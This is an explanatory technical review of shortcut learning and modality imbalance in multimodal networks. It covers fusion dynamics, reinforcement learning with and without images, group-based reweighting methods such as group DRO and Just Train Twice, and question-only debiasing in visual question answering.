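In these linear networks, the one-modality phase normally ends on its own, and with enough data it does no lasting harm. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 inputs per modality on 700 examples, both the early-fusion and late-fusion networks ended with a lower error on new data than any single-modality network could reach.

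With only 70 training examples, fewer than the 100 inputs, the late-fusion network learned the faster modality and then began to overfit it, fitting chance patterns in the examples. Its error on new data rose during the plateau, although its training error hardly changed.

Developers often limit overfitting with early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out data is lowest. Here the error was lowest before the network had learned the second modality, so early stopping would have left the network biased towards the first. With longer training the network learns the second modality, but by then it has overfitted the first and may do worse than a network trained on the first alone. The early-fusion network did not have this problem, because it had learned both modalities before it began to overfit.

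Held-out data from the same distribution as the training data may not reveal the problem either, because the shortcut works on them too.

### What does not carry over to large models

Some of the theory also holds for nonlinear networks. Two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, closely followed the predicted time ratios when the target was a weighted sum of the inputs. But early fusion failed on some nonlinear targets. One such target added a number from A to the "exclusive or" of two values from B, which depends on whether the two values differ. Late-fusion networks always learned this task, while early-fusion networks sometimes learned only the simple part from A. Separate layers let the late-fusion networks extract the more complicated feature from B.

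*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the analysis of saddles to several other kinds of network, including simplified versions of the attention layers in language models. These networks can also learn in stages, beginning with solutions that need few neurons or attention heads. But the stages depend on the data and on small starting weights, and the same networks can learn smoothly from different starting weights.

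The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4, makes each update equally strong in all the directions it contains. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed a simplified version of Muon and found that linear networks trained with it avoided the saddles and learned all features at once.

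Muon can still learn shortcuts. Dragutinović and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits with an extra pixel whose position indicated the correct label. When the pixel was faint, ordinary gradient descent did better than Muon on digits without the pixel, because it learned the shapes first. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent learned the pixel first, and Muon did better. Learning one feature at a time therefore helps or hurts depending on which feature is strongest.

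Large vision-language models also do not usually start from small random weights of about the same size in both modalities, as the formula assumes. Most developers join an image encoder to a language model after training each separately for a long time. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) examined this in audio-visual networks by combining encoders from different stages of separate training. Unequal training made one encoder much stronger than the other before joint training began, and could make audio dominate from the start. A language model's prior training may have a similar effect when its connection to the image encoder is new, but the linear theory does not estimate the size of that effect.

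Experiments on large models have not settled whether early fusion would help. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch and found that models with and without a separate image encoder reached about the same loss for the same amount of computation. They call the design with an encoder late fusion, but it counts as intermediate fusion in Zhang, Latham and Saxe's terms because the two inputs share many layers after the encoder. Overall loss doesn't show how much each model used the images. *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models* (2026) states that unified models inevitably worsen competition between modalities, but as a remark in its discussion of earlier work, not as a result.

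A pretrained model can also fail to use information that it has already encoded. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review, describes Billa's study of five speech and vision models. Simple classifiers could recover the non-text information from the models' internal representations, and a small, targeted fine-tune corrected the models' failure to use it. In the linear theory, by contrast, the weights that would carry the second modality have not yet grown.

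Models sometimes neglect the text rather than the image. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) suggests that networks rely on whichever modality best predicts the training target. In VQA, the text is often the better predictor. In robot data, the scene often reveals the task, so the model learns to ignore the written instruction. This is a plausible reading of existing results, but it differs from the linear theory, in which a network can start with the less predictive modality, as in the worked case.

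### Competition, greedy learning and collapse

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains the same bias in nonlinear networks by analysing late-fusion classifiers with a smoothed version of ReLU. Near zero, the output of such a unit rises as a power of its input, so a modality's small early lead grows even faster than in a linear network. For each class, the network first learns from the modality whose random starting weights best match a useful feature, after allowing for signal strength. By chance, this can be the weaker modality, though less often.

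The network can then classify most training examples from the winning modality and eventually fits the rest as well. The other modality's weights stay near their starting values until training has almost converged. Training error reaches zero, but the network fails on new examples where the winning modality contains too little information. Huang and colleagues show that the test error is approximately

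p_A μ_A + p_B μ_B

where p_A is the probability that the network learns a class from A, and μ_A is the share of examples in which A is insufficient. If A is insufficient in 2% of cases and B in 6%, and each is equally likely to win, the error is about 4%. A network trained only on A would have an error of about 2%. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real classifier of items with pictures and text, where the best single-modality network beat the joint one.

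Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, put more emphasis on speed. According to their "greedy learner" hypothesis, a network relies on the modality from which it learns fastest and then stops learning from the others. They tested this in networks with intermediate fusion, where each modality has its own branch and the branches exchange information. For a branch that mainly processes A, they measured how much it gains from B:

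u(B | A) = (accuracy with A and B − accuracy with A alone) / accuracy with A and B

In a hand-gesture task with colour and depth video, the value was 0.63 for depth given colour but only 0.01 for colour given depth, so the network was relying almost entirely on depth.

Wu and colleagues also trained networks on two copies of the same input. Many of these networks still relied mostly on one copy, but overall they favoured neither. Networks trained on two different modalities relied more, on average, on one particular modality. Chance can therefore produce an imbalance, as in Huang and colleagues' theory, while differences between the modalities influence which one usually dominates. Wu and colleagues' networks had a separate loss for each modality, but *MILES* (2025) reports the same behaviour in networks trained on a single joint loss.

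To correct the imbalance, Wu and colleagues tracked how fast each branch learned and added training steps for the slower one. They tested this on digits shown as both a grey and a coloured picture, where colour predicted the digit reliably only in training. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 91.0%. RUBi, which adjusts the loss using a single-modality model, scored 44.8%. On two more realistic datasets, the gain from balancing was at most 1.3 points.

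*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) traces "modality collapse", in which a model ends up relying on only some of its inputs, to the layers that combine the modalities. Gradient descent tends to use few independent directions in these layers, so the same neurons often carry useful features from one modality and noise from another. The network cannot suppress the noise without also losing the useful features, so the noise remains and cancels out what the second modality could have contributed. The paper's remedies act on the encoders, for example by first training the neglected modality's encoder to imitate the dominant one.

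All four accounts allow a network to do well in training without making full use of both modalities, but they disagree about the effect of shared layers. Shared layers help the second modality catch up in Zhang, Latham and Saxe's linear networks, whereas shared neurons suppress it in Chaudhuri and colleagues' account. Both effects may occur in the same network, since the linear theory does not consider this kind of interference between noisy features.

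The cause also affects how much reweighting can help. If the network has stopped learning because the first modality leaves little error, giving more weight to the examples it gets wrong can restore some of that error. If noise and useful features share the same neurons, reweighting the examples does not directly separate them.

### Reinforcement learning with and without images

Developers also train vision-language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. *Same Reward, Different Skills* tests whether this teaches a model to use images. Its first experiment trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems with GRPO, the method Singla and colleagues used, and kept the image encoder fixed. The four training conditions differed only in what came with each question: its real image, a text description of the image, a plain grey image or no image.

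Before training, the model answered 17.5% of the test problems correctly with their images and 6.8% without them. The table shows the average gains over three runs.

| Supplied during training | Gain with real test images, in points | Share of the real-image gain | Gain without test images, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Text description | 17.1 | 72% | 3.7 |
| No image | 13.7 | 57% | 4.4 |
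| Grey image | 12.5 | 52% | 3.2 |

Training without visual information produced more than half of the gain. For the 7-billion-parameter version, training on grey images produced 78% of it. Better formatting does not explain this, because the share was about the same on questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer. The gains nearly disappeared when the test images were missing, so a blind test after training would not have revealed that the model had learned most of its improvement without images.

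In further tests on the smaller model, training on real images improved its reading of a marked value by 14.3 points, and training on grey images improved it by 13.8. Its ability to find a named point in a plot hardly changed with real images (+1.8 points) and became slightly worse with grey ones (−2.8). In two longer runs with real images and a trainable encoder, accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while the score for finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

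The second experiment used questions that the model could not answer from the text. Each question came with a plot of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. A second version of the plot moved that point sideways, which changed the answer but not the question. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested on plots with 20. Its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100.

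This time, training on grey images produced almost no gain, even when the test used real images. After 30 steps, models trained on real images scored 35.4 points higher on average over four runs. The image encoder was again frozen, so the language model had learned to make better use of visual information it was already receiving.

Another condition kept the real images but added a written description that was enough to answer the training questions. The model earned almost the same reward as before, answering 97–99% of the training questions correctly by step 30. But when tested on images alone, it gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 after training without the description. The images, the reward and the amount of training were the same, so the shortcut itself reduced what the model learned from the images.

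In GRPO, as in the linear networks, success with one input leaves little to learn from the other. GRPO learns from differences in reward among a group of answers to the same question, here five. If each answer has a 50% chance of being correct, about 94% of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. If the chance is 97%, only about 14% do. A shortcut that makes nearly every answer correct therefore removes most of the signal that could have improved the use of the image.

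The experiment also varied the share of plot questions in the training data. Training on ordinary questions alone lowered accuracy on the 20-point plots by 1 percentage point. Accuracy rose by 27.5 percentage points when a third of the questions were about plots, and by 33 when all of them were. Training only on plots lowered accuracy on a set of ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%, while the one-third mixture kept it at 51.9%. The plots are artificial, and the paper leaves natural images, for which it is harder to establish that a question needs its image, to future work.

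## Weighting examples by group, and when large networks ignore the weights

The simplest way to weight training examples is to sort them into groups and give examples in small groups more weight. Each group combines a label with a value of the shortcut attribute, so this method requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

The standard test for these methods is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and it can use the background as a shortcut because most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training examples. Researchers compare methods by worst-group accuracy, which is the model's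 lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

The Waterbirds shortcut is entirely in the image, and most research on group weights uses models with one kind of input. The same calculation works for multimodal data, where the attribute might be a word in the question or an object in the image.

### Inverse-frequency weights and their cost

The usual group weight is the inverse of the group's frequency:

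wᵢ = 1 / p_g

Here p_g is the share of training examples in the same group as example i. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the data, so each one gets a weight of about 86. All groups then have the same total weight, like the yellow and green bananas in the earlier example.

Large weights on a few examples make the training loss a less reliable estimate. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

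n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If losses vary about equally in all groups, the weighted average is as noisy as an ordinary average over n_eff examples, where n_eff is the effective sample size. Suppose a dataset has 9,998 ordinary examples with weight 1 and 2 exceptions with weight 4,999 each. The weights add up to 19,996 and their squares to 49,990,000, so n_eff is 19,996² / 49,990,000, or about 8. The two exceptions carry half the total weight. If both happen to show a bird on a fence, a model can reduce the loss as much by detecting fences as by learning a feature shared by thousands of birds.

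When G groups have equal total weight, the effective sample size is always less than G² times the size of the smallest group. For Waterbirds, that limit is 16 × 56 = 896, however many photographs the other groups contain. Further shortcuts make the problem worse by creating smaller groups. If two independent shortcuts each mislead in 5% of examples, both mislead in only 0.25%, or 25 examples in 10,000.

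### Weights that follow the worst group

Inverse-frequency weights assume that the smallest groups need the most attention, but a small group can be easy and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights from the losses instead. It looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest average loss:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the average loss on group g. The algorithm from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats three steps:

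1. Draw an example from one of the groups and multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
2. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model on the example, in proportion to its group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, η is 0.1, and their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2. After each weight has been updated ten times, the weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. In real training, the harder group's loss usually falls as its weight grows, which slows the shift.

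The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and two other datasets. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is the shortcut because few blond people in the data are men. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a shortcut for predicting contradiction.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Inverse-frequency weighting | Group DRO |
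|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The researchers implemented the inverse-frequency weights by sampling all groups equally often, and they tuned the regularisation and training time of every method. The gains came with a drop in average accuracy, from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds with group DRO. On MultiNLI, fixed weights did worse than no weights, apparently because they gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little.

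Better fixed weights might not solve this. If the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues give an example with two data points where the larger of the two losses can be as low as 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a solution where it is 1.0.

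### Using a first model's errors when groups are unknown

Both methods need a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) avoids this by training a first model briefly, then training a second model on the same data with each example the first got wrong repeated a fixed number of times. The first model tends to learn the shortcut early, so its errors are concentrated among examples where the shortcut misleads. In visual question answering, a model that sees only the question can serve as the first model.

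Training of the first model must stop at the right time. If it stops too early, most of the data ends up on the list, and if it runs too long, the model fits every example and the list is empty. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the data worked best.

The next table gives worst-group accuracies. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups are a shortcut to the label "toxic".

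| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, even though its lists consisted mostly of examples from outside the worst group. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the worst group, but these examples made up only 19.1% of the list. On CelebA, the figures were 94.7% and 9.4%.

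Some of the other examples on the list were useful too. Waterbirds are rare on any background, and when Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the list, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every listed example with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work mainly by changing the proportions of the groups, with little effect from which members of a group it repeats.

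Just Train Twice still needs some group labels for choosing its settings. Choosing them by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the worst-group score to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the ordinary models in the table. A validation set of 119 labelled examples was enough for Waterbirds, so labelling can take little work, but someone must still know what the shortcut is.

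### Wrong labels also get more weight

The errors counted against a first model include mislabelled examples that it classifies correctly. Suppose a dataset has 9,900 yellow bananas and 100 green ones, and 1% of each colour have the other colour's label. A first model that always answers "yellow" disagrees with the labels of 99 correctly labelled green bananas and 99 yellow bananas mislabelled as green. Half of its counted errors are therefore labelling mistakes.

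If the second stage repeats each listed example 20 times, the mislabelled share of yellow bananas, counting repeats, rises from 1% to about 17%. With 99 repeats, which would roughly balance the two colours if all the labels were right, it rises to 50%.

Knowing the groups does not prevent this, because the label is part of what defines the group. A yellow banana mislabeled "green" counts as a green one and gets the same large weight. The smaller the true group, the more easily mislabeled examples outnumber the real ones. Even the Waterbirds benchmark contains some wrong labels, as LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) note in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*.

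### Why the weights can lose their effect

Weights matter most when a model cannot fit every training example and has to trade some errors against others. Large networks can often fit them all. If the loss on a waterbird on land is already close to zero, multiplying it by 86 leaves it close to zero.

The simplest case to analyse is a two-class linear classifier trained with the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. The loss on example i is log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)), where the margin mᵢ is positive if the classification is correct and its absolute value grows with the classifier's confidence. Suppose the data are separable, so that some linear classifier gets every example right. Doubling all its parameters then doubles every margin and lowers every loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at finite parameter values, so with long training the parameters keep growing and only their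 direction settles.

Write mᵢ = s γᵢ, where s is the overall size of the parameters and γᵢ depends only on their direction. Once s is large, the weighted loss on an example is approximately

wᵢ exp(−s γᵢ) = exp(−s (γᵢ − ln(wᵢ) / s))

A weight of wᵢ thus has the same effect as reducing γᵢ by ln(wᵢ)/s. For a weight of 86, the reduction is about 0.45 when s is 10 but only 0.0045 when s is 1,000. As s grows, the effect of the weight disappears, and training approaches the maximum-margin solution, the direction in which the smallest γᵢ is as large as possible. This solution is the same for any positive weights, but a weight of zero removes the example and can change the solution.

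This exact result assumes unlimited training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* found something similar in practice: weights had little effect on deep networks after long training without extra regularisation. Group DRO can fail in the same way, since a model with almost no loss on any example also has almost no loss on its worst group. When Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained networks to fit the CelebA training data, worst-group accuracy under both ordinary training and group DRO was at or near 100% on the training set and 41.1% on the test set.

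### Larger networks and the cost of memorising

A network can fit every training example without using the shortcut, by learning the right feature and memorising the examples that feature misclassifies. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, asked why networks often don't do this. An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to fit all its training data.

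Among image classifiers of different widths trained on CelebA with inverse-frequency weights, the narrowest, which could not fit all the training data, had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the networks grew wider, the average error fell, but the worst-group error rose to over 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted all the training data.

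Their explanation is that training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. They tested this on 3,000 artificial examples with a nearly noiseless shortcut that was right 90% of the time and a true feature that was much noisier. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise the 300 exceptions. With the noise they added, even the best classifier based on the true feature would get about 16% of the examples wrong, so a model that uses that feature has to memorise about 480. The shortcut requires less memorisation, and large models relied on it. When the shortcut was right only half the time, using it would have required memorising 1,500 examples, and large models did better than small ones.

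On this account, discarding ordinary examples should help because it makes the true feature easier to use. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data with weights had a similar average error, 11.3%, but a worst-group error of 25.6%.

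Discarding data can also do harm if it balances only the labels and not the groups. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the labels, which does not require knowing the shortcut, and fine-tuned pretrained networks for a long time. On CelebA, giving blond people more weight or sampling them more often helped at first, but worst-group accuracy later collapsed, probably because the networks overfitted the few blond men. Discarding enough non-blond people to balance the classes worked better. On Waterbirds, however, discarding landbirds also removed most of the rare landbirds on water and lowered worst-group accuracy. Discarding some of the larger class and sampling the smaller one more often worked best on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

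They also found that larger pretrained networks generally had better worst-group accuracy with a suitable form of balancing, so size is not harmful in itself. The 2020 experiments changed only network width or the number of random features, whereas a larger pretrained network may also start with better features.

### Keeping the network from fitting everything

One remedy is regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tried early stopping and an L2 penalty at 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength. The L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

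| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, until the data are fitted | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation without group weights reduced performance on the worst group. A regularised network cannot fit every example, and the average loss is lowest when the unfitted examples come from the small groups. Group DRO changes which examples are left unfitted. Early stopping also favoured the modality learned faster in the late-fusion networks of the previous section, so it is risky unless the loss already corrects for the shortcut.

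Small groups still overfit more than large ones under a strong penalty. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, gives small groups more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

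### Changing the margin instead of the weight

Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, move the group's number inside the exponential. With a simplified loss and labels yᵢ of 1 or −1, the two approaches are:

- Weighting: w_g exp(−yᵢ q(xᵢ))
- Tempering: exp(−f_g yᵢ q(xᵢ))

Here q(xᵢ) is the network's output. As the output grows, a weight in front of the exponential matters less and less, while the factor f_g matters more. For a broad class of networks, training approaches a solution in which each example has a margin of at least 1/f_g. Setting f_g to 0.5 for a rare group doubles the margin required for its examples. This makes them harder to memorise and can make the true feature easier to use than memorisation.

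Without a strong L2 penalty, tempering had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 82.1% for weighting and 88.3% for group DRO. It also beat group DRO on Waterbirds (88.7% against 86.0%) but not on MultiNLI (75.9% against 77.7%). The group DRO figures are the same as those Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues reported with early stopping, so not all the models compared were trained until they fitted the data.

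In a separate test on CelebA, weighting worked best in a network of width 20 (85.0%) and tempering worked best in one of width 100 (86.7%). Tempering can use a larger network, but the gain here was small. The best factor also depends on how informative the shortcut and the true feature are, so Lu and colleagues recommend tuning it rather than calculating it from group sizes.

### Retraining only the last layer

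A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the true feature. If so, changing how the last layer combines the features is enough to correct the reliance on the shortcut. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who froze every layer but the last, which they retrained on held-out data with groups of equal size. The results were similar to those of group DRO.

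Automatic Feature Reweighting does this without group labels for training. It trains a network normally on 80% of the data and then uses the other 20% to retrain the last layer, with weights

wᵢ ∝ β_y exp(−γ p̂ᵢ)

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label, β_y corrects for unequal numbers of each label, and γ sets the strength of the weighting. With γ = 4.4, an example whose correct label has a probability of 0.05 gets about 52 times the weight of an example with the same label and a probability of 0.95. On Waterbirds, this value gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, close to an equal split.

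Using held-out data avoids a problem with Just Train Twice, which is that a fully trained network makes almost no errors on its own training data. The network still makes errors on new examples where the shortcut misleads, so Qiu and colleagues can use an ordinary trained network. Retraining its last layer often takes less than a minute. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) also found that retraining the classifier on separate data compared well with group DRO and Just Train Twice.

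Last-layer retraining cannot help a multimodal model use the second modality if joint training stopped before the network learned useful features from it, because the last layer can only weight features the network already has.

### Group information in CLIP fine-tuning

CLIP is a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a text. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors, and training moves the vectors of matching images and captions together and those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP can classify a photograph of a bird without further training by comparing it with texts such as "a photo of a waterbird" and choosing the closest, which is called zero-shot classification.

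Captions rarely mention everything in a picture. If most captioned photographs of landbirds show land, a model can learn to represent the text "a photo of a landbird" as close to images of land. In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that three CLIP models had zero-shot worst-group accuracies of 27.5% to 41.0% on Waterbirds. Choosing the prompt wording separately for each image raised these to between 41.3% and 47.8% without any training.

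Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, use groups to change what CLIP learns. Their loss moves the embeddings of waterbirds on water closer together and away from those of waterbirds on land and landbirds. If the images have no background labels, a version of the loss for the text encoder uses descriptions that name the background. They train only the final layers that project images and text into the shared space.

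A method that adds new terms to the loss raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 23% for one CLIP model and 32% for another, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and left average accuracy unchanged. This shows that group information is useful in an image-text model, but it does not test reweighting, because the method does not weight the examples.

To find unknown shortcuts, Yang and colleagues run an object detector and compare CLIP's accuracy on images with and without each object. For example, CLIP recognised baby pacifiers less well when no baby was present. A person then has to decide which differences are shortcuts. A model that fails on boats without water is relying on a shortcut, but yellow paint is a reasonable, if imperfect, clue that a car is a taxi. *SPELUNKA* (2026) automates more of the search by captioning images and using a language model to propose associations.

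### Weights from image descriptions

Text can also supply the groups for reweighting. In *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025) extract phrases such as "a big smile" from image captions and cluster those with similar meanings into features. They then measure how often each pair of features occurs together, and a person can pick the pairs that are likely to mislead a classifier.

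For a target such as "cat" and a shortcut such as "couch", they choose sampling weights that satisfy

P(couch | cat) = P(couch | no cat)

After weighting, the presence of a couch no longer predicts whether a cat is present. Weighting raised the worst-group accuracy of a cat classifier from 84.9% to 90.6%. For televisions, with chairs as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 84.2%, and the average over the groups also rose slightly. Receding hairlines were harder, and the unweighted classifier often missed them in people without grey hair. For this task, the method used captions written by a vision-language model and raised worst-group accuracy from 18.6% to only 33.7%.

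Captions leave things out, and the features extracted from them correlated at only about 0.55 with the datasets' own object labels. The measured links between features correlated better, at about 0.78, because omissions in single captions partly average out. The weights can only correct for features that captions mention, and Zhang, Fryer and colleagues handle these features one pair at a time. The experiments test captions as a source of weights, but the trained classifiers take only images as input, so the results do not show that such weights make a multimodal model use both inputs.

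### Scale in 194 vision-language models

Larger CLIP-type models might rely less on shortcuts even without correction. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They all classify by matching images with text, and none were fine-tuned or trained on reweighted examples for the tests. The study measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, because the background and a nearby object both usually match the type of car.

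The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if the score always rises with size and near 0 if there is no consistent trend.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Increasing the size raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with 12 increases and 13 decreases. In one series, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the models grew. These results are stronger evidence that size is an unreliable remedy than that it does harm.

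These results are consistent with the idea that larger models get better at using context, though they do not directly test the memorisation account, which concerns models that fit all their training data. On UrbanCars images, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both shortcuts pointed to the right answer and 0.16 when both were misleading. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was almost the same in the two cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

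The content of the training data also seemed to matter. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered set of about 2 billion image-text pairs, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. Because the two groups of models also differ in architecture, the paper goes too far in attributing this gap to curation alone. Models trained on MetaCLIP2, another curated set, with 2.5 billion pairs, averaged only 49.7%.

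## Reweighting with a question-only model in visual question answering

A model given only the question can supply training weights without group labels. If it assigns the correct answer a high probability, a text shortcut is enough to solve that example, and training can give that example less weight. This is called a bias-only model because it has access only to the suspected shortcut. Engineers still have to suspect that the shortcut is in the question, but they do not have to list the words and answers involved.

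Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2021, when VQA models chose from a fixed list of answers. Scores from before 2025 are weak evidence of how well current models use images. The methods remain in use, for example in medical VQA.

### Weights from the question-only model's errors

Let bᵢ be the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct answer of example i. The simplest weight is

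wᵢ = 1 − bᵢ

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, compared their own methods with this direct weighting. In the earlier example with 90 yellow and 10 green bananas, a question-only model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1. Each yellow example therefore gets a weight of 0.1 and each green one 0.9, so each colour has a total weight of 9. Group weights produce the same balance.

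The balance is exact only when there are two possible answers. If three answers make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the data, their total weights are in the proportion 16 : 12.75 : 4.75. The most common answer is still the best guess, but by a much smaller margin.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) uses a more general weight, (1 − bᵢ)^γ, with γ set to 2 in its experiments on text. For the bananas, this gives weights of 0.01 and 0.81, and totals of 0.9 and 8.1. A model without the image would now do best to answer "green", so weights that are too strong can replace a bias with its opposite.

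*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a paper on text, weights each example by 1 / (c^λ + ε), where c is the bias-only model's confidence, λ sets the strength and ε prevents division by zero. Despite its title, the paper weights examples directly rather than using the product of experts described below. The weight can single out exceptions only if c is the confidence in the correct answer. A question-only model is equally confident in "yellow" whether the banana is yellow or green, so using its confidence in its own top answer would give both examples the same weight.

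Direct weighting also needs examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Clark and colleagues tested a case without clear exceptions, using MultiNLI, the sentence-inference dataset from the previous section. They gave each training example an extra token that usually ruled out one of the three labels but did not distinguish between the other two. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 almost every time, so nearly all the weights were the same. On test examples with random tokens, accuracy was 70.4% with weighting and 68.1% without it. A model trained with random tokens reached 78.9%.

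The opposite problem occurs when the bias-only model also learns the exceptions. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) found that in image classification, exceptions interfered with learning the bias even when they made up only 1% of examples, so some of them got low weights. A question-only VQA model could likewise learn an exception by memorising the answer to an unusually worded question.

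### RUBi's mask and two losses

RUBi, the method from Cadene and colleagues, adds a question-only branch to a VQA model and trains the two together:

1. The main model computes a score for each answer from the image and the question.
2. The branch takes the encoded question and computes one number per answer. A sigmoid function converts these numbers to values between 0 and 1, which form a mask.
3. RUBi multiplies each answer's score by its mask value and computes the cross-entropy of the result. This main loss updates the main model, including its question encoder, and the network that produces the mask.
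4. A separate classifier predicts the answer from the branch's output before the sigmoid. The cross-entropy of this prediction is the second loss. It updates the branch and its classifier but not the shared question encoder, because that could teach the encoder the shortcut.
5. After training, the engineers remove the branch and use the main model's scores without the mask.

In the paper's example, the question is about the colour of a banana, and the mask value is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for the other colours. If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.8 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the mask lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to about 0.30, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The yellow banana therefore contributes less to the total loss, and the green one more.

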